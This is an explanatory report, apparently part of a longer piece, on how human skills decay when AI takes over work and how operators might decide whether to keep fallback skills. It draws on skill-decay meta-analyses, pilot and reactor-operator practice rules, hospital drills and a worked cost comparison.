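Psychologists have measured forgetting much more directly than the model does. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Without use, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

These figures give a rough timetable for refresher training. If a skill fades by the same proportion each month, people will have lost a fifth of their gain in accuracy after about two months and a fifth of their gain in speed after about four. A yearly drill would come too late for anyone who needed to keep four-fifths of either gain.

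They also put the forgetting rate b for accuracy at about 0.11 a month, more than fifty times the rate Park and colleagues estimated for pilots. The pilots had decades of experience and were still flying, whereas the reports mostly measured how much people retained after a training course. How much practice is enough also depends on the learning rate. If full-time practice gives a learning rate of 1 a month, the minimum share in the Park model is about 10%, but at 0.2 a month it is about 35%. An operator would need to measure how quickly its own staff relearn.

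*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a review that combined 178 results, suggests that the mental skills used in a control room fade faster than manual ones. It measured losses in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary. Performance fell by 1.15 on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. An operator who is out of practice may therefore work almost as fast as before but make many more mistakes, which a drill that measures only speed would not detect.

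People also lost much less skill when they were tested in the same conditions they had trained in, although only four results came from different conditions. Staff who practise in a quiet classroom might do worse in a noisy control room. Only three of the results covered gaps of more than a year, so the review is weak evidence about forecasters who haven't worked by hand for five years.

In medicine, how quickly skills decline depends on the task. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline within four to six months of training, but skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay* found that medical students' skill at difficult keyhole surgery tasks declined after as little as 11 weeks.

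*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that beginners still had about 76% of their improvement in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. A service may therefore be able to quickly restore some of the skill it has stopped practising.

Much of this evidence concerns beginners. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found little data on fully qualified doctors. In about four-fifths of the studies it reviewed, researchers had tested retention mainly to judge a training course. Experienced staff may forget more slowly, but they are also the hardest for a service to replace.

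### Rules for pilots and reactor operators

Some industries already require people to keep practising. The federal rule *Pilot qualification* (eCFR) requires US airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, though they can use an approved simulator. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, a pilot who misses the deadline has to requalify under supervision, with exercises that include an engine failure during take-off and an instrument approach in the lowest permitted visibility.

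A rule that counts landings is easy to enforce, but three landings a quarter give pilots little practice at navigation and diagnosis, the skills the Boeing 747 pilots in the earlier simulator study struggled with most.

Nuclear reactor operators have to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, according to eCFR. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time job. But they work these shifts with the plant's normal automation, so the shifts keep them familiar with the plant but don't show that they could run it if the automation failed. Regular lectures cover emergency procedures and other subjects where exams and experience at the plant have shown a need, according to FindLaw. A service that relies on AI could copy this by using the results of each drill to decide what to teach next.

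No similar quota applies to flying by hand. The US aviation regulator's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (FAA, 2017) advises airlines to avoid quotas such as ten hours a month unless they have scientific evidence for them, although Park and colleagues cite it as, in effect, a policy of mandatory practice. It encourages pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival, and leaves the decision to the captain. It also tells airlines to let pilots practise with different combinations of automation, which is useful preparation for losing only part of a system.

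The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) added more detailed guidance on flying by hand, monitoring the aircraft and managing automation. Europe's regulator is more cautious about hand-flying practice on passenger flights. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise, considering the weather, traffic and the crew's experience. It also advises them to track how far flights stray from normal precision and adjust their policies accordingly. This advice isn't binding, and airlines' policies range from using full automation except at take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible.

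Pilots may not get enough practice at manual flying even when regulators encourage it. ICAO (2024), the United Nations aviation agency, cites an industry survey in which 62% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean said their airline did not allow unrestricted manual flying.

Neither the FAA alert nor the EASA bulletin gives costs or measures how much skill its advice preserves. Aviation shows that regulators can require recent experience for a job, but it hasn't established how many hours would be enough. Even if it had, a figure for pilots would be of little use for grid operators.

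### Hospital drills and the price of practice

Hospitals prepare for computer failures by keeping paper forms and telephone procedures. The forms can replace a computer's record-keeping but not an AI system's judgement. If AI normally decides which scans a radiologist should read first, a drill has to test whether staff can find the urgent ones themselves. The drill should also last long enough for a queue to build up, because a department may cope for an hour but not for a whole day.

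Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing both a complete loss of the AI tool and periods when its output gets worse. They also suggest giving less experienced staff regular tasks without AI, to find out whether the tool is speeding up their learning or hiding a loss of skill. A hospital could announce a drill for complete loss in advance, but it would have to keep a drill for worse output secret from participants and have someone ready to stop a wrong recommendation from reaching a patient.

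One drill is unlikely to have a lasting effect. Liu and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies of general resilience training at work, which found a small benefit soon after training (0.26 standard deviations) that had mostly faded by later follow-ups (0.07). That training taught people to cope with pressure in general, and trials have not yet shown which exercises best prepare people for the loss of an AI system.

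The output lost to regular practice is easier to estimate. The radiologist in the earlier example reads 40 scans a day alone and 60 with AI. Working one day in five without AI cuts the weekly total from 300 to 280, which gives up a fifth of the gain from AI. If a better AI raises the daily figure to 200, the same unaided day reduces the weekly total by 160 scans instead of 20. The same amount of practice therefore sacrifices more output as AI improves.

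A cheaper method is for radiologists to record their own opinion of some scans before they see the AI's. Patients still get the benefit of the AI, and the department learns how accurate its staff would have been alone. This maintains their diagnostic skill but doesn't give them practice at handling a full day's work without the AI, so the hospital would still need an occasional drill.

### When to let a skill go

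Practice takes time that people could spend on something else. Park and colleagues tested this objection with a two-skill version of their model. When people put the time they saved on one skill into the other, their average skill rose slightly above its level without AI. The benefit lasted only while AI couldn't do the second job too. They also accept that a narrow tool can be safe. Calculators replaced arithmetic by hand, but few services would become more resilient if their engineers practised it.

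No amount of practice would let people take over some tasks, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds or screening a million card payments a day. Training staff to try would waste their time and could give managers false confidence. For equipment that AI controls, Sharma and Pursiainen point to international standards work on adding safety functions that don't use AI.

Conventional software may also be a better fallback than a person who is out of practice. Suppose the typical error in forecasting electricity demand is 800 megawatts for the AI, 1,000 for a practised forecaster, 1,100 for an old statistical program and 1,500 for a forecaster who hasn't done the job for five years. If the AI failed, the program would do better than the out-of-practice forecaster and only slightly worse than the practised one.

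Software needs upkeep too, like the old forecasting program in the hypothetical control room, which lost its data feeds. Running a forecast on the program every day would show whether it still works. The control room would still need people who understand the grid well enough to improvise.

The choice should depend on what a practised person adds to the next-best fallback. For each option, an operator can add the yearly cost of keeping it ready to the expected yearly loss, which is the chance of needing the fallback that year multiplied by the harm that would still occur. That harm should include harm to patients, customers and other services. The operator should keep the option with the lowest total.

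Suppose a hospital can spend £300,000 a year on staff practice or £50,000 on maintaining a conventional program. A serious AI failure would cost £2 million with practised staff, £5 million with the program and £10 million with neither.

| Fallback | Yearly total if the chance of failure is 5% | Yearly total if it is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Practised staff | £400,000 | £600,000 |
| Conventional program | £300,000 | £800,000 |
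| None | £500,000 | £1.5 million |

The hospital should let the skill lapse if it expects a failure about once in 20 years, and keep it if it expects one about once in seven. The two options cost the same when the chance of a failure is about 8% a year. If no program could do the job, practice would be worth paying for even at 5% a year, which is once in 20 years.

The hospital won't know the chance that precisely, so it should check whether the answer changes across the range it considers plausible. If it does, the hospital should give a lot of weight to how easily it could reverse a mistake. A skill that people can relearn in a month is fairly safe to drop if the supplier has to give six months' notice before withdrawing its model, though the notice wouldn't help in a sudden outage. A skill that takes five years to learn, and that only two people still have, is much harder to get back.

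Some skills are also useful outside outages. A forecaster who no longer needs to forecast by hand may still need experience of doing so to recognise a bad AI forecast or teach a recruit what a plausible one looks like. Before dropping such a skill, the operator could compare how many planted errors people catch with and without recent practice. It should also run the service on the replacement fallback for at least a full day, while it still has people who could take over if the fallback failed.
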